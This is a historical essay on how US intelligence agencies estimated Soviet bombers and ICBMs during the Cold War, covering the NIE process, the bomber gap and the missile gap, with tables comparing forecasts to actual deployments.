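# Worst-case estimates of Soviet forces, from the bomber gap to Team B

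## How the United States estimated Soviet forces it could not see

For most of the Cold War, US intelligence agencies had to estimate from incomplete evidence how many nuclear bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, how many it would have in five years, how well the weapons would perform and what Soviet leaders wanted them for. The agencies made large mistakes in both directions. In the 1950s they forecast far more intercontinental bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union built. In the 1960s they forecast too few missiles, and from the mid-1970s they overestimated how quickly new weapons would arrive.

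Most of these forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which give the agreed judgment of all the US intelligence agencies on a question, with any dissents in footnotes. The CIA has since declassified many NIEs, and *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury 1996) collects forty-one on Soviet strategic forces alone. Historians can therefore compare the forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union deployed.

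### What the analysts had to go on

By 1949 the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had blocked almost every ordinary way of learning about them. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) describes how tight border security kept agents from moving in and out, and how better protection of telephone and telegraph lines left little to intercept. Travelers and intercepted mail yielded little more. Police were everywhere inside the country. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a historical essay, a visitor to Moscow saw plenty of soldiers but not the bases, weapons and factories behind them. The main exceptions were the May Day parade and the annual air shows, where foreign attachés (military officers serving at embassies) could look at new equipment, though Soviet officials knew who was watching and chose what to show.

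In 1950 the United States got its current information on Soviet military installations mainly from Germans returning from the Soviet Union. American interrogators questioned released prisoners of war, and separate programs debriefed German scientists whom the Soviets had taken east after 1945. The United States also held captured German photographs of Soviet territory, but these were quickly going out of date. Air Force and Navy crews flew along the Soviet borders and made short flights inland where they found gaps in the radar cover. One crew flew 450 miles inland and photographed the Siberian town of Igarka. In April 1950 Soviet fighters shot down a US Navy patrol plane over the Baltic, and from that year they attacked even aircraft that only came near the border.

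By 1956 the United States had better but still incomplete information about Soviet forces. Radar stations in Turkey had begun to track missile tests from the Soviet range at Kapustin Yar, and Western agencies had tapped Soviet military telephone lines from tunnels in Vienna and Berlin. In July 1956 the CIA first flew the U-2, a high-altitude photographic aircraft, over the Soviet Union, and it immediately became the most important American source on the country. President Eisenhower approved flights into Soviet airspace only reluctantly, and he stopped them after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

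Satellites took over the photography, and by 1961 their pictures were changing the estimates. That year analysts also had an unusually valuable spy, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who was passing the CIA secret and top-secret issues of *Military Thought*, the journal in which Soviet officers argued about how to fight a nuclear war. But Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, judges in his history *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that espionage supplied much less over the whole period than technical collection did.

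By 1976 the United States could count Soviet missile launchers with enough confidence to sign treaties about them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had produced their first agreements in 1972, and each side used its own satellites and sensors to check the other's compliance. But photographs of launchers did not show how accurate the missiles were or what Soviet leaders hoped to gain from the force as a whole. To judge the leaders' aims, analysts had to turn from hard data (photographs, signals and measurements) to soft data (writings, speeches and human reports), which are useful only once interpreted.

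### How an NIE came to be written

The system dates from October 1950, when General Walter Bedell Smith became Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), the official who ran the CIA and presided over the other agencies. He set up an Office of National Estimates with a small staff of drafters and a senior Board to review their work. The Office began an estimate by circulating terms of reference, in effect a list of questions, and each agency sent back a written contribution. The staff turned these into a draft, and the Board revised it. Representatives of the agencies argued through the draft paragraph by paragraph before their chiefs met to approve the final text.

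In the mid-1950s, the CIA, the State Department, the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the Joint Staff, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI took part in military estimates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) joined after it was created in 1961. An ordinary National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) took six to eight weeks. The big papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months, and the agencies tried to finish them in November or December, in time for the US budget. Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates for most of the 1950s and 1960s, reckoned in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that a thousand people or more might have contributed to a major estimate, many of them without knowing it.

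An NIE was formally the DCI's own paper, and the agencies did not vote on its contents. Even if three agencies agreed with each other and disagreed with the Board, the Board's view stayed in the text and theirs went into a footnote. The drafters therefore didn't have to find wording vague enough for everyone to sign. The footnotes also gave the armed services a place to defend their own programs. Members of the Board noticed, for example, that when the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it objected to any suggestion that the Soviet Union had little interest in building one.

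Even when people agreed on the wording of an estimate, they could disagree about what it meant. In 1951 the agencies approved an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility." When members of the Board compared notes afterward, one had meant odds of about 80 to 20 in favor of an attack and another had meant 20 to 80.

For most of the 1950s, the U.S. military services produced the figures for Soviet forces, with the Air Force estimating aircraft, the Navy ships, and the Army divisions. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, officials generally understood that military intelligence belonged to the services, and the early directors of central intelligence accepted this. The CIA also had few military analysts of its own. Its drafters could modify the services' numbers but had little to replace them with.

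A dispute over manpower in 1960 showed how weak some of those numbers were. In January the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would cut his armed forces, which he put at 3,624,000 men, by a third. The current NIE put them at 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, then DCI, ordered a fresh look, and the new figures that each service submitted for its Soviet counterpart added up to an even higher total. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify their claims in detail, and in many cases, Garthoff reports, they could not. The new estimate accepted Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct." Garthoff tends to favor the CIA's record over the services', but all the services signed the lower figure. Earlier estimates had also been too low at times. Through the early and middle 1950s they stayed between 4 and 4.5 million men, while the real total climbed to nearly 6 million in 1952–53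 and then fell back to about 4 million.

The CIA built up its own military analysis in the 1960s. In 1973 William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the Office of National Estimates and its Board and gave their work to National Intelligence Officers. Each officer covered a region or a subject and relied on the intelligence agencies to draft the estimates, and no standing panel of colleagues reviewed the result.

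### Four questions inside one estimate

A single forecast of, say, Soviet missiles five years ahead rolls together several questions that call for different evidence:

1. What exists now? Photographs can settle this, if they cover the right places.
2. What could the Soviet Union build? The answer depends on factories, materials, skilled labor and the state of the technology.
3. What will it build? This turns on decisions that Soviet leaders may not have made yet.
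4. What is the force for? Here the analyst is judging intentions: deterring an attack, winning a war, putting pressure on neighbors, or some mixture.

Intelligence officers of the 1950s had a doctrine for separating what a rival could do from what it would do. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, written while he served on the Board of National Estimates, Abbot Smith defined a capability as a course of action within a foreign nation's power that would affect US security if carried out. Predicting what the nation would actually do was riskier, and Smith thought it required luck as well as knowledge.

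He also separated gross from net capabilities. Gross capabilities are the probable maximum scale of attack that a force could mount, before any losses. Net capabilities are what the attack would achieve against the opposition it would meet. If the United States and the Soviet Union grow stronger in the same proportion, their gross capabilities rise but their net capabilities stay the same. Policymakers need the net figure, but the NIEs mostly offered the gross one, because the armed services held that only people with access to American war plans could work out how American forces would fare. Smith thought the services exaggerated the difficulty. The services still held this position in 1980, when the DCI and the military intelligence chiefs disagreed so sharply over it that the main NIE on Soviet strategic forces was issued with two rival sets of key judgments.

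NIE 11-56, the March 1956 estimate of Soviet gross capabilities to attack the United States through mid-1959, shows how easily judgments about Soviet capabilities and intentions became mixed. The drafters warned that their figures described forces the Soviet Union could acquire and was likely to acquire, and that they could not say with confidence that it would have them. They also admitted that the evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary. To project forces to 1959, they had to add their own view of what Soviet leaders would think they needed, and they assumed those leaders would put a substantial effort into long-range bombers. The count of future aircraft therefore already included a judgment about Soviet intentions and could not serve as independent evidence of them.

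Analysts could use the same figures for a best estimate or a worst-case estimate. A best estimate is the analyst's judgment of what is most likely true. A worst-case estimate is the most dangerous possibility that the evidence does not rule out, and planners use it to decide what they must be ready for. Both are legitimate, but treating worst-case assumptions as a best estimate is an error called worst-casing.

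Military habit encouraged worst-case estimates. The stricter teachers of military intelligence held that an officer must never leave an enemy capability off the list just because it seemed improbable, and some held that the commander should prepare for every item as if it were certain to happen. This makes sense for a general with one battle to fight. National estimators could not follow it literally, since a large country can do far too many things, but the habit of assuming the worst persisted. Between 1946 and 1952, Garthoff found, the agencies produced a series of worst-case estimates of a Soviet attack, usually setting it eighteen months to two years ahead of each estimate, so the date kept moving later.

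Estimators leaned toward overestimates because they believed an underestimate might end in defeat, whereas an overestimate would only lead the United States to buy more defense than it needed. Elected leaders should have decided whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the worst one. According to Garthoff, nobody ever put that choice to them directly, and analysts sometimes made it themselves by raising their estimates to be safe.

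### The weapons and the episodes

A heavy bomber could fly from the Soviet Union to the United States and return. A medium bomber could reach targets in Europe and Asia, but to strike most of North America it needed refueling in the air or a crew willing to make a one-way trip. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach the other superpower. By the mid-1960s both sides were putting theirs in silos, which are hardened underground launchers. ICBM counts in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) cover launchers ready for use, not spare missiles in storage. The initial operational capability (IOC) of a new weapon is the date when trained units first have a small number ready. For Soviet ICBMs, the estimators set that number, rather arbitrarily, at ten launchers.

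Two more terms matter for the 1970s. A MIRVed missile (from "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle") carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target, so a country can add warheads without adding launchers. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. The difference between a CEP of 300 meters and one of 600 hardly matters against a city, but it can decide whether a silo survives. The West gave the Soviet weapons their names, using "SS" and a number for land-based missiles and a word beginning with B for bombers, such as Bison or Backfire.

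The table lists the main episodes and the direction of each error, following Garthoff's comparison of the estimates with what was later learned. Team B, in the last row, was a panel of outside critics whom Director of Central Intelligence George Bush allowed to write a rival estimate. As photography improved, the serious mistakes were less often about numbers and more often about performance and purpose.

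| Estimates made in | Subject | Direction of the error | Main question at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | Too high | What exists now, and what the Soviet Union will build |
| 1957–61 | ICBMs | Too high; the Air Force furthest out, the Army and Navy nearest | What the Soviet Union will build |
| 1963–68 | ICBMs | Too low | What the Soviet Union will build |
| Mid-1970s to early 1980s | Backfire bomber | Air Force too high on its intercontinental role; CIA close | What the aircraft can do, and what it is for |
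| Early 1970s, then 1977–80 | ICBM accuracy | Too low, then too high | How well existing missiles perform |
| 1976 | Team B's rival estimate | Too high on several weapons | What the whole force is for |

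## Counting a force from a few sightings: the bomber gap, 1954 to 1958

The "bomber gap" was the belief, strongest in Washington from 1955 to 1957, that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers. Two new Soviet aircraft prompted it. The Bison was a four-engine jet that looked comparable to the American B-52, and the Bear was a slower turboprop with a longer range. Western observers first saw a Bison at the May Day parade of 1954. Within three years US agencies were forecasting a Soviet force of 800 heavy bombers, about five times as many as the Soviet Union ever had in service.

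### From ten aircraft to forty

Accounts of the bomber gap usually begin with an air display in Moscow in 1955. According to CIA's historical essay on the period, ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers took them for at least 20. Analysts then allowed for the bombers they had not seen. Some part of any air force is always under repair, so the number in the air understates the number owned:

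aircraft owned = aircraft seen ÷ share of the force able to fly

The analysts estimated a total of up to 40 Bisons, which implies they thought as little as half the force might be able to fly on a given day.

Both steps doubled the number, and both were mistaken. The first counted each pass as a separate aircraft. The second added aircraft assumed to be under repair, as some would be on an ordinary day, but the ten Bisons in the parade were probably all the Soviet Union had built by then.

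The date of this flypast is uncertain. CIA's essay dates it to Aviation Day in one place and May Day in another. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, reports that ten Bears and Bisons passed the stand six times in July 1955. The date matters because the forecast had already jumped by mid-May. In 1954 the agencies had expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. On 17 May 1955 they approved NIE 11-3-55 (11 stands for the Soviet Union and 55 for the year), published as CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955). It forecast 400 jet heavy bombers and 300 turboprops by mid-1959.

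A display in July came too late to cause that jump, but the ten Bisons may have contributed to it if they flew around May Day. The May estimate credited the Soviet Union with 20 Bisons for mid-1955, the number that counting those ten twice would give. The CIA essay describes the Bear's first public appearance, in July 1955, as a second shock, but the agencies had already counted 20 Bears in May.

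### From forty aircraft to 700

The May 1955 estimate set out the Soviet long-range bomber force year by year. The figures are authorized strengths, the number of aircraft the units were supposed to have. The last column gives the totals.

| Mid-year | Bull (piston-engine medium) | Badger (jet medium) | Bison | Bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1,160 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 1,400 |
| 1956 | 840 | 400 | 80 | 80 | 1,400 |
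| 1957 | 400 | 650 | 200 | 150 | 1,400 |
| 1958 | 100 | 700 | 350 | 250 | 1,400 |
| 1959 | 0 | 700 | 400 | 300 | 1,400 |

The drafters admitted that they had "no firm intelligence" on the mix of aircraft the Soviet Union planned, and they listed the assumptions they had used instead, including that the authorized size of the force would stay the same. Most of that force consisted of Bulls, obsolescent copies of the wartime American B-29. In their projection, the drafters retired the Bulls, gave 700 places to the Badger and filled the other 700 with heavy bombers.

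So the flypast can explain only a small part of the forecast. Sightings showed that the Bison existed and suggested that a factory was producing it in large numbers, but the figure of 700 came from the number of places to fill.

The other two assumptions were that the Bear was in series production and that the Soviet Union was devoting a major production effort to "a massive intercontinental air attack capability." The second comes close to assuming what the estimate was supposed to determine. The agencies also believed that the Soviet aircraft industry was working at about a quarter of its capacity. If so, the Soviet Union could have built almost any number of bombers it wanted.

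NIE 11-56, issued in March 1956, repeated the forecast of 400 Bisons and 300 Bears. The agencies now estimated that operational units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, and they expected Soviet factories to have built about 700 Bisons by mid-1959. To get from 40 to 700, the factories would have to build nearly 16 a month for three and a half years.

The drafters wrote in the foreword that they had filled the gaps in their evidence with "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements." They reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it mandatory to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do it even as their missiles improved, and would therefore put a substantial effort into long-range bombers.

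The second step turned out to be wrong. By the late 1950s at the latest, Soviet leaders had decided to concentrate on ICBMs, and they apparently never considered the Bison a satisfactory aircraft. The drafters had listed a shift toward missiles among the reasons their figures might need revision, but they did not change the figures to allow for it. They then used the forecast force to calculate an attack on the United States in mid-1959, in which 815 bombers would set out and about 640, including 415 heavy bombers, would reach their target areas.

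In January 1957 the agencies raised the forecast again. SNIE 11-6-57, a special estimate published as CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. The agencies cited some evidence, including an increase from 48 to 61 long-range bomber regiments during 1956. They also argued that the total was consistent with Soviet "strategic requirements," which they had estimated themselves.

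The Army's intelligence chief dissented. To get from 40 Bisons in October 1956 to 500 in mid-1960, the Soviet Union would have to add more than ten a month, but the evidence showed that it had been adding a steady two or three a month for some time. He proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons, with the low end based on current production. Even 180 was too high, but his range showed how much of the forecast depended on an increase in production that nobody had yet seen.

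State, the Navy and the Joint Staff joined the Army in another footnote, asking to add a warning that the Soviet Union might put less effort into heavy bombers and that nobody could be confident of the 1960 figures. In March 1956, every agency had agreed to include a similar warning in the foreword itself.

### The forecasts and the outcome

The next table compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union acquired. From November 1957, the agencies gave one combined figure for heavy bombers and aerial tankers (aircraft that refuel others in flight).

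| Estimate issued | Heavy bombers believed in service | Heavy bombers forecast | Tankers forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | – | About 100 by mid-1959 (jets only) | 850 by 1959 |
| May 1955 | 40 | 700 by mid-1959 | No number |
| March 1956 | 75 | 700 by mid-1959 | 350–400 by 1960–61 (from the 1956 estimates) |
| January 1957 | 75 | 800 by mid-1960 | About 150 feasible by mid-1960, against a need of 350 |
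| November 1957 | 90–150, with tankers | 400–600 by 1960, with tankers | In the bomber figure |
| 1958 | 100–125, with tankers | 100–200 by 1960, with tankers | In the bomber figure |
| Outcome | | Never more than about 150 | About 70 |

The outcome figures come from Garthoff, who counts about 50 heavy bombers fitted out as tankers in addition to the 150. His total agrees with the CIA's, which in 1962 estimated 170 to 200 bombers and tankers combined.

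The number of Bisons built is harder to establish. CIA's essay gives fewer than 100, but CIA analysts estimated that the Moscow plant was still producing slightly under two a month in 1960, and The National Interest's *The Soviet Myasischev M-4 Molot Made America Fear the Bomber Gap* dates the end of production to 1963. The agencies thought the Soviet Union had built about 40 by July 1956. At two a month after that, the total would have passed 100 around the start of 1959 and 200 by 1963. Either output was lower in some years, the factory estimates were still too high, or the essay leaves some aircraft out. As a rough check, Garthoff gives a total of 200 heavy bombers and tankers. If about 100 of those were Bears, as the essay indicates, about 100 Bisons were in service, compared with the 500 the agencies had forecast.

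The tanker forecasts rested on even less evidence. In 1954, when the agencies predicted 850 tankers, the Soviet air force had no experience of refueling in flight. By May 1955 the agencies had found no tankers in operational units and detected no refueling, but they judged that Soviet factories could build tankers "in required numbers."

By January 1957 the estimators had good evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a refueling system. They reasoned that 500 Bisons would need about 350 tankers, but doubted that the factories could build that many as well as the bombers. The tanker requirement was based on a bomber forecast, which was based on another assumed requirement. The ratio of seven tankers to ten Bisons may have been reasonable. For about 100 Bisons it gives 70 tankers, roughly the number the Soviet Union acquired. The match may be luck, though, since some of those tankers were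 converted bombers.

### What the photographs and the factories changed

In the summer of 1956 the Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. Senate Democrats were seeking an extra $1.16 billion for the Air Force, according to the newspaper report *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. In July U-2 aircraft photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says that the photo interpreters found no Bisons at any of them and could end the controversy.

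That overstates what the pictures proved. The agencies knew of about 25 home bases for long-range bombers. If all the Bisons had been at three of them, photographing nine bases at random would have missed every Bison about one time in four. The photographs made it very unlikely that 100 Bisons were spread across the bases, but they could not rule out a few dozen at two or three airfields. In November 1956 a memorandum from the CIA Director's office, *Reconnaissance* (1956), still described large gaps in what the United States knew about Soviet forces.

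Factory analysis also limited the estimates, because an air force cannot fly more bombers than its factories have built. Plant No. 23 in Moscow built the Bison, and observers had seen few of them there. In mid-1956 CIA analysts cut their estimate to at most 27 Bisons built by the end of 1955. If they were right, the agencies' figure of 40 in operational units on 1 January 1956 was impossible. But the factory figures also had errors. The same analysts thought the total had reached 56 by the end of June, an increase of nearly five a month, while the agencies' joint estimate for that date was about 40.

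In November 1956 the CIA began to issue new Bison production figures based on U-2 photographs, without naming the source. Some members of Congress suspected that someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force, or had lowered the new ones to hold down spending. Nobody could answer them without revealing the U-2. The CIA's security office also kept the photographs from many CIA analysts and would not allow the information into the agency's publications.

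Secrecy slowed the correction, but it probably mattered more that the forecast rested on a belief about what Soviet leaders would need in 1960. Photographs and factory studies could show how many bombers existed but could not directly refute that belief. The agencies raised the forecast to 800 in January 1957, after the U-2 flights. In that estimate they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to cut back its heavy bombers before it had a substantial ICBM force, which they did not expect before mid-1960.

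Repeated failures over short periods undermined the forecast. In August 1956 the agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in units by mid-1957. On 16 May 1957 the Office of National Estimates found 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. In CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the Office conceded that the shortfall called the figure of 800 into question. It also noticed that the Soviet Union was building more medium bombers than expected.

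The Office nevertheless put off the revision until that year's annual estimate. It had some inconclusive evidence that Bison production was finally rising, and it doubted that it was wise to publish a new bomber figure separately from the other military forecasts. Twelve days later the agencies approved another paper that repeated the forecast of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears.

The agencies reduced their estimate in two stages. In November 1957 they approved NIE 11-4-57, CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), which projected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The Air Force held that the figures covered bombers alone, the Navy preferred the low end, and the Army and the Joint Staff thought the whole range was too high.

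A year later the forecast range for 1960 was 100 to 200 bombers. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared the two estimates for the White House and recorded that the range had changed because the agencies now believed the Soviet Union had probably decided, within the last year or so, against a rapid buildup with its existing heavy bombers. Once the agencies dropped the assumed requirement, their forecast fell to roughly what the factories were producing.

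### Whether the flypast was a deception

Later writers attributed the overestimate to a deliberate Soviet hoax. This is plausible, since Soviet officials controlled what foreigners could see, and the ten Bisons reportedly changed formation between passes, which takes planning. But the CIA's essay bases its account of the episode on a history by the British scholar Lawrence Freedman, and it cites no Soviet order or witness to show whom the display was meant to impress. With only ten bombers, the organizers might have sent them around again to impress the Moscow crowd.

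The agencies investigated a possible hoax at the time. A scientific panel under James Killian had urged a broader search for Soviet deception, and the CIA responded with *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957). The paper set aside the evidence that nobody could have faked, assumed that everything else was fake, and asked whether the Soviet Union would have gained enough to justify the trouble.

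On 26 April 1956, competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together, which set a minimum count of heavy bombers that could not have been faked. The Soviet Union could have faked evidence of more bombers fairly easily, but the drafters thought it unlikely that a hoax had inflated their count for mid-1956. The Soviet Union had passed up easy ways of raising the count, and the latest evidence, much of which Soviet officials could have withheld or altered, had lowered it. This argument is reasonable for 1956, but it leaves open whether the Soviet Union had tried a hoax in 1955 and then stopped.

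The drafters were less sure about the forecast. They considered whether the Soviet Union might be continuing a slow bomber program to make Americans expect a large force in 1960. They could not disprove this, but rejected it on the general grounds that the Soviet Union needed a powerful intercontinental force, would depend on bombers for some years, and so would build them. The 1956 foreword had used the same reasoning. The drafters also acknowledged that direct Soviet evidence about future strength was "so slight as to exert little influence upon our judgment," and that they might be deceiving themselves.

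It is possible but unproven that the flypast was meant to deceive. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would have added about 30 Bisons to a count in 1955. The hundreds of bombers forecast for 1959 and 1960 came from American assumptions about the size of the force and what Soviet leaders would want.

### Checks for a count from samples

The case suggests several checks for anyone who has to estimate a whole force from the part that is visible.

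1. Count only objects that cannot be the same one seen twice. The 34 bombers in the air together in April 1956 gave a firm minimum, which successive passes cannot do.
2. Find out how the sample arose before scaling it up. A correction for aircraft under repair suits a routine day at an airfield. At a parade, the owner may be showing everything that flies.
3. Get the minimum and the maximum from separate sources. Sightings can supply the first and factory output the second, and a contradiction between them exposes an error in one or the other.
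4. Turn the forecast into a rate. "Five hundred Bisons by 1960" sounded possible to most of the agencies. "More than ten a month, against two or three now" would have prompted them to ask what was going to change.
5. Recalculate the forecast without the sighting. If the answer hardly moves, it is mainly a judgment about the rival's plans, and the analyst should tell the reader so.
6. Attach a near-term figure to every long forecast and decide in advance how large a miss will force a revision. The agencies had such a figure for mid-1957. It was about three times too high, and they kept the forecast of 800 until the next annual estimate was due.

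## Projecting a force not yet built: the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

By November 1957, when the agencies began to cut their bomber forecast, they were worried about a newer Soviet weapon, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). On 26 August the Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test. In October and November it launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2, from the same test range. US analysts soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of ICBMs by the early 1960s, many more than the United States then planned to have. Politicians and journalists called the difference the "missile gap."

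Analysts thought the danger would be greatest in mid-1961, but at that point the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in service. The figure comes from a history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

Analysts had at least started their bomber forecasts from aircraft already in service, but they had to project the ICBM force before they could confirm any launcher outside the test range.

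### Sputnik and the first ICBM forecast

Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes Sputnik as a psychological shock to the American public. Intelligence analysts also changed their forecasts quickly. In March 1957, the agencies conceded in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* that "positive intelligence is minimal" on Soviet missiles, and they expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. By December 1957, in CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, they had moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

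They had reasons to move it. Soviet crews had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since 1953, with few failures in flight. The Soviets had also announced that Sputnik 2 weighed 1,120 pounds. Analysts reasoned that if a two-stage rocket had lifted that weight, the same rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles.

The launches showed that the Soviet Union could build a very large rocket, but not how many it would build. In December the agencies nevertheless estimated how many missiles it would have and when, in SNIE 11-10-57, published as CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected up to 10 prototype missiles with trained units between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviet Union could then have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, between mid-1960 and mid-1962. *The Soviet ICBM Program* notes that both the 10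 and the 500 were "arbitrarily defined." The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy doubted that ICBM tests had even begun, and thought the first two launches were mainly rehearsals for the satellites.

The next year's estimate, NIE 11-5-58, appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The agencies now expected ten missiles in 1959, and thought the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. They had "no direct evidence" that it was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. In a footnote they explained that the numbers measured Soviet capacity, not probable stockpiles.

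So both documents estimated what the Soviet Union could build. Readers could easily take them as forecasts of what it would build, and the agencies encouraged this by adding that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force as early as practicable.

Later accounts misreport these figures. Kaplan attributes the 500 to an NIE of November 1957 and dates the force to the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 in a crash program. In a paper filed with CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the former estimator Howard Stoertz dated it to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, which leaves out the "at most three years." Kaplan also argues that Air Force Intelligence took its old forecast of 500 bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs." The agencies had forecast 500 Bisons eleven months earlier. The documents don't show where the figure of 500 missiles came from, but it was arbitrary, and Kaplan's explanation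 is plausible.

### How analysts assembled a forecast

From 1959 the agencies tried to estimate the probable force, and they counted missiles on launchers. This took five linked judgments.

| Link | What analysts knew | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Test firings | Nearly every successful launch, and some failures | Little |
| IOC date | How the tests were going | Trained units had about ten missiles by 1 January 1960 |
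| Production | Two cities where factories might be assembling ICBMs | One or two plants working at a normal Soviet pace |
| Launch sites | No confirmed site outside the test range | 50 to 100 new launchers a year |
| Soviet goal | Speeches, doctrine and private remarks | Enough missiles to threaten US bomber bases |

Sherman Kent of the Office of National Estimates drafted a briefing note in February 1961, now in the CIA file, in which he felt that analysts stood on "reasonably firm ground" on Soviet ICBM testing and performance. He described their evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal." They would have preferred to give no numbers, he explained, but did so because the ICBM was too important to leave out.

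The date for Soviet initial operational capability (IOC) is a small example of worst-casing, in which a cautious planning assumption became part of a best estimate. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a 1960 estimate with the same title as the earlier one, recommended 1 January 1960 "for planning purposes," though the agencies admitted that they could not fix the date with certainty. The Navy preferred mid-1960 or later. The Army thought the Soviet Union could have fired a few missiles in January, but probably only from its test facilities, and agreed that the earlier date was prudent. By June 1961 the agencies were describing 1 January 1960 as the date on which most of them estimated the Soviet Union had reached IOC.

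Estimates of Soviet ICBM production relied partly on Khrushchev's announcement, early in 1959, that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of the missiles. Analysts could not find the factory, but they believed him because the tests had gone well and enough time had passed for production to begin. Parkinson and Potter report that in June 1959 the CIA's missile specialists Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow accepted the claim as fact. For the forecast issued in February 1960, the agencies based the low figure on the output of one plant and the high figure on the output of two.

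NIE 11-8-61 of June 1961, published as CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), contains a fuller calculation of missile production. A single large factory might reach 10 to 15 missiles a month after an 18-month start-up. By mid-1961 it would have built 200 to 300, of which 125 to 200 would have gone to military units after subtracting those used for tests and space launches. The arithmetic is sensible, but nobody had identified such a factory.

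The agencies approved NIE 11-8-59 (the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*) in February 1960, and called their judgment of the Soviet goal the "critical feature" of the estimate. They calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging the air bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US nuclear bomber force. They rejected that number because it would take a crash program and still leave the United States able to retaliate. They settled on a smaller force of 140 to 200 launchers, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if Soviet leaders thought one was coming.

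The bomber forecasts had rested on the same kind of assumed requirement. The Air Force disagreed about the goal. It thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority," so it forecast 880 launchers by mid-1964. There was too little evidence on production and deployment to settle the argument.

### Six estimates and their dissents

The table gives forecasts of ICBM launchers, except in the first two rows, where the agencies counted missiles that the Soviet Union was able to deploy.

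| Estimate | Mid-1961: main text | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1961: Army and Navy | Mid-1963: main text | Mid-1963: Air Force | Mid-1963: Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 (December 1957) | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NIE 11-5-58 (1958) | 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of range |
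| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | About 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | 10–25 at the time of issue | – | – | – | – | – |
| Launchers deployed | 4 | | | 91 | | |

The Army and Navy's early projections were not much closer to the true number than anyone else's. The February 1960 estimate gives their figure for mid-1961 as about 140 missiles, not the 50 that Kaplan reports. The lower figure dates from that August, in an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes. A CIA briefing of May 1961 confirms the split at 50 and 200.

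By June 1961 the Army and Navy's estimate of the Soviet missile force was almost exactly right, and they had good arguments for it. The missile, which the West called the SS-6, weighed about twice as much as the American Atlas, could not hold its fuel for long, and could be transported over any distance only by rail. They thought the United States would have noticed any large program to build launchers for it. They also pointed out that Soviet engineers usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or at the same time as the first operational site, and that no trial site had appeared until 1960.

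They also had a motive, since a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's claim on the defense budget and left more for the other services. Naval intelligence had a reputation for doubting Soviet technology, because its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The motive and the reputation help explain why other agencies discounted their arguments about the SS-6, though neither makes those arguments weaker.

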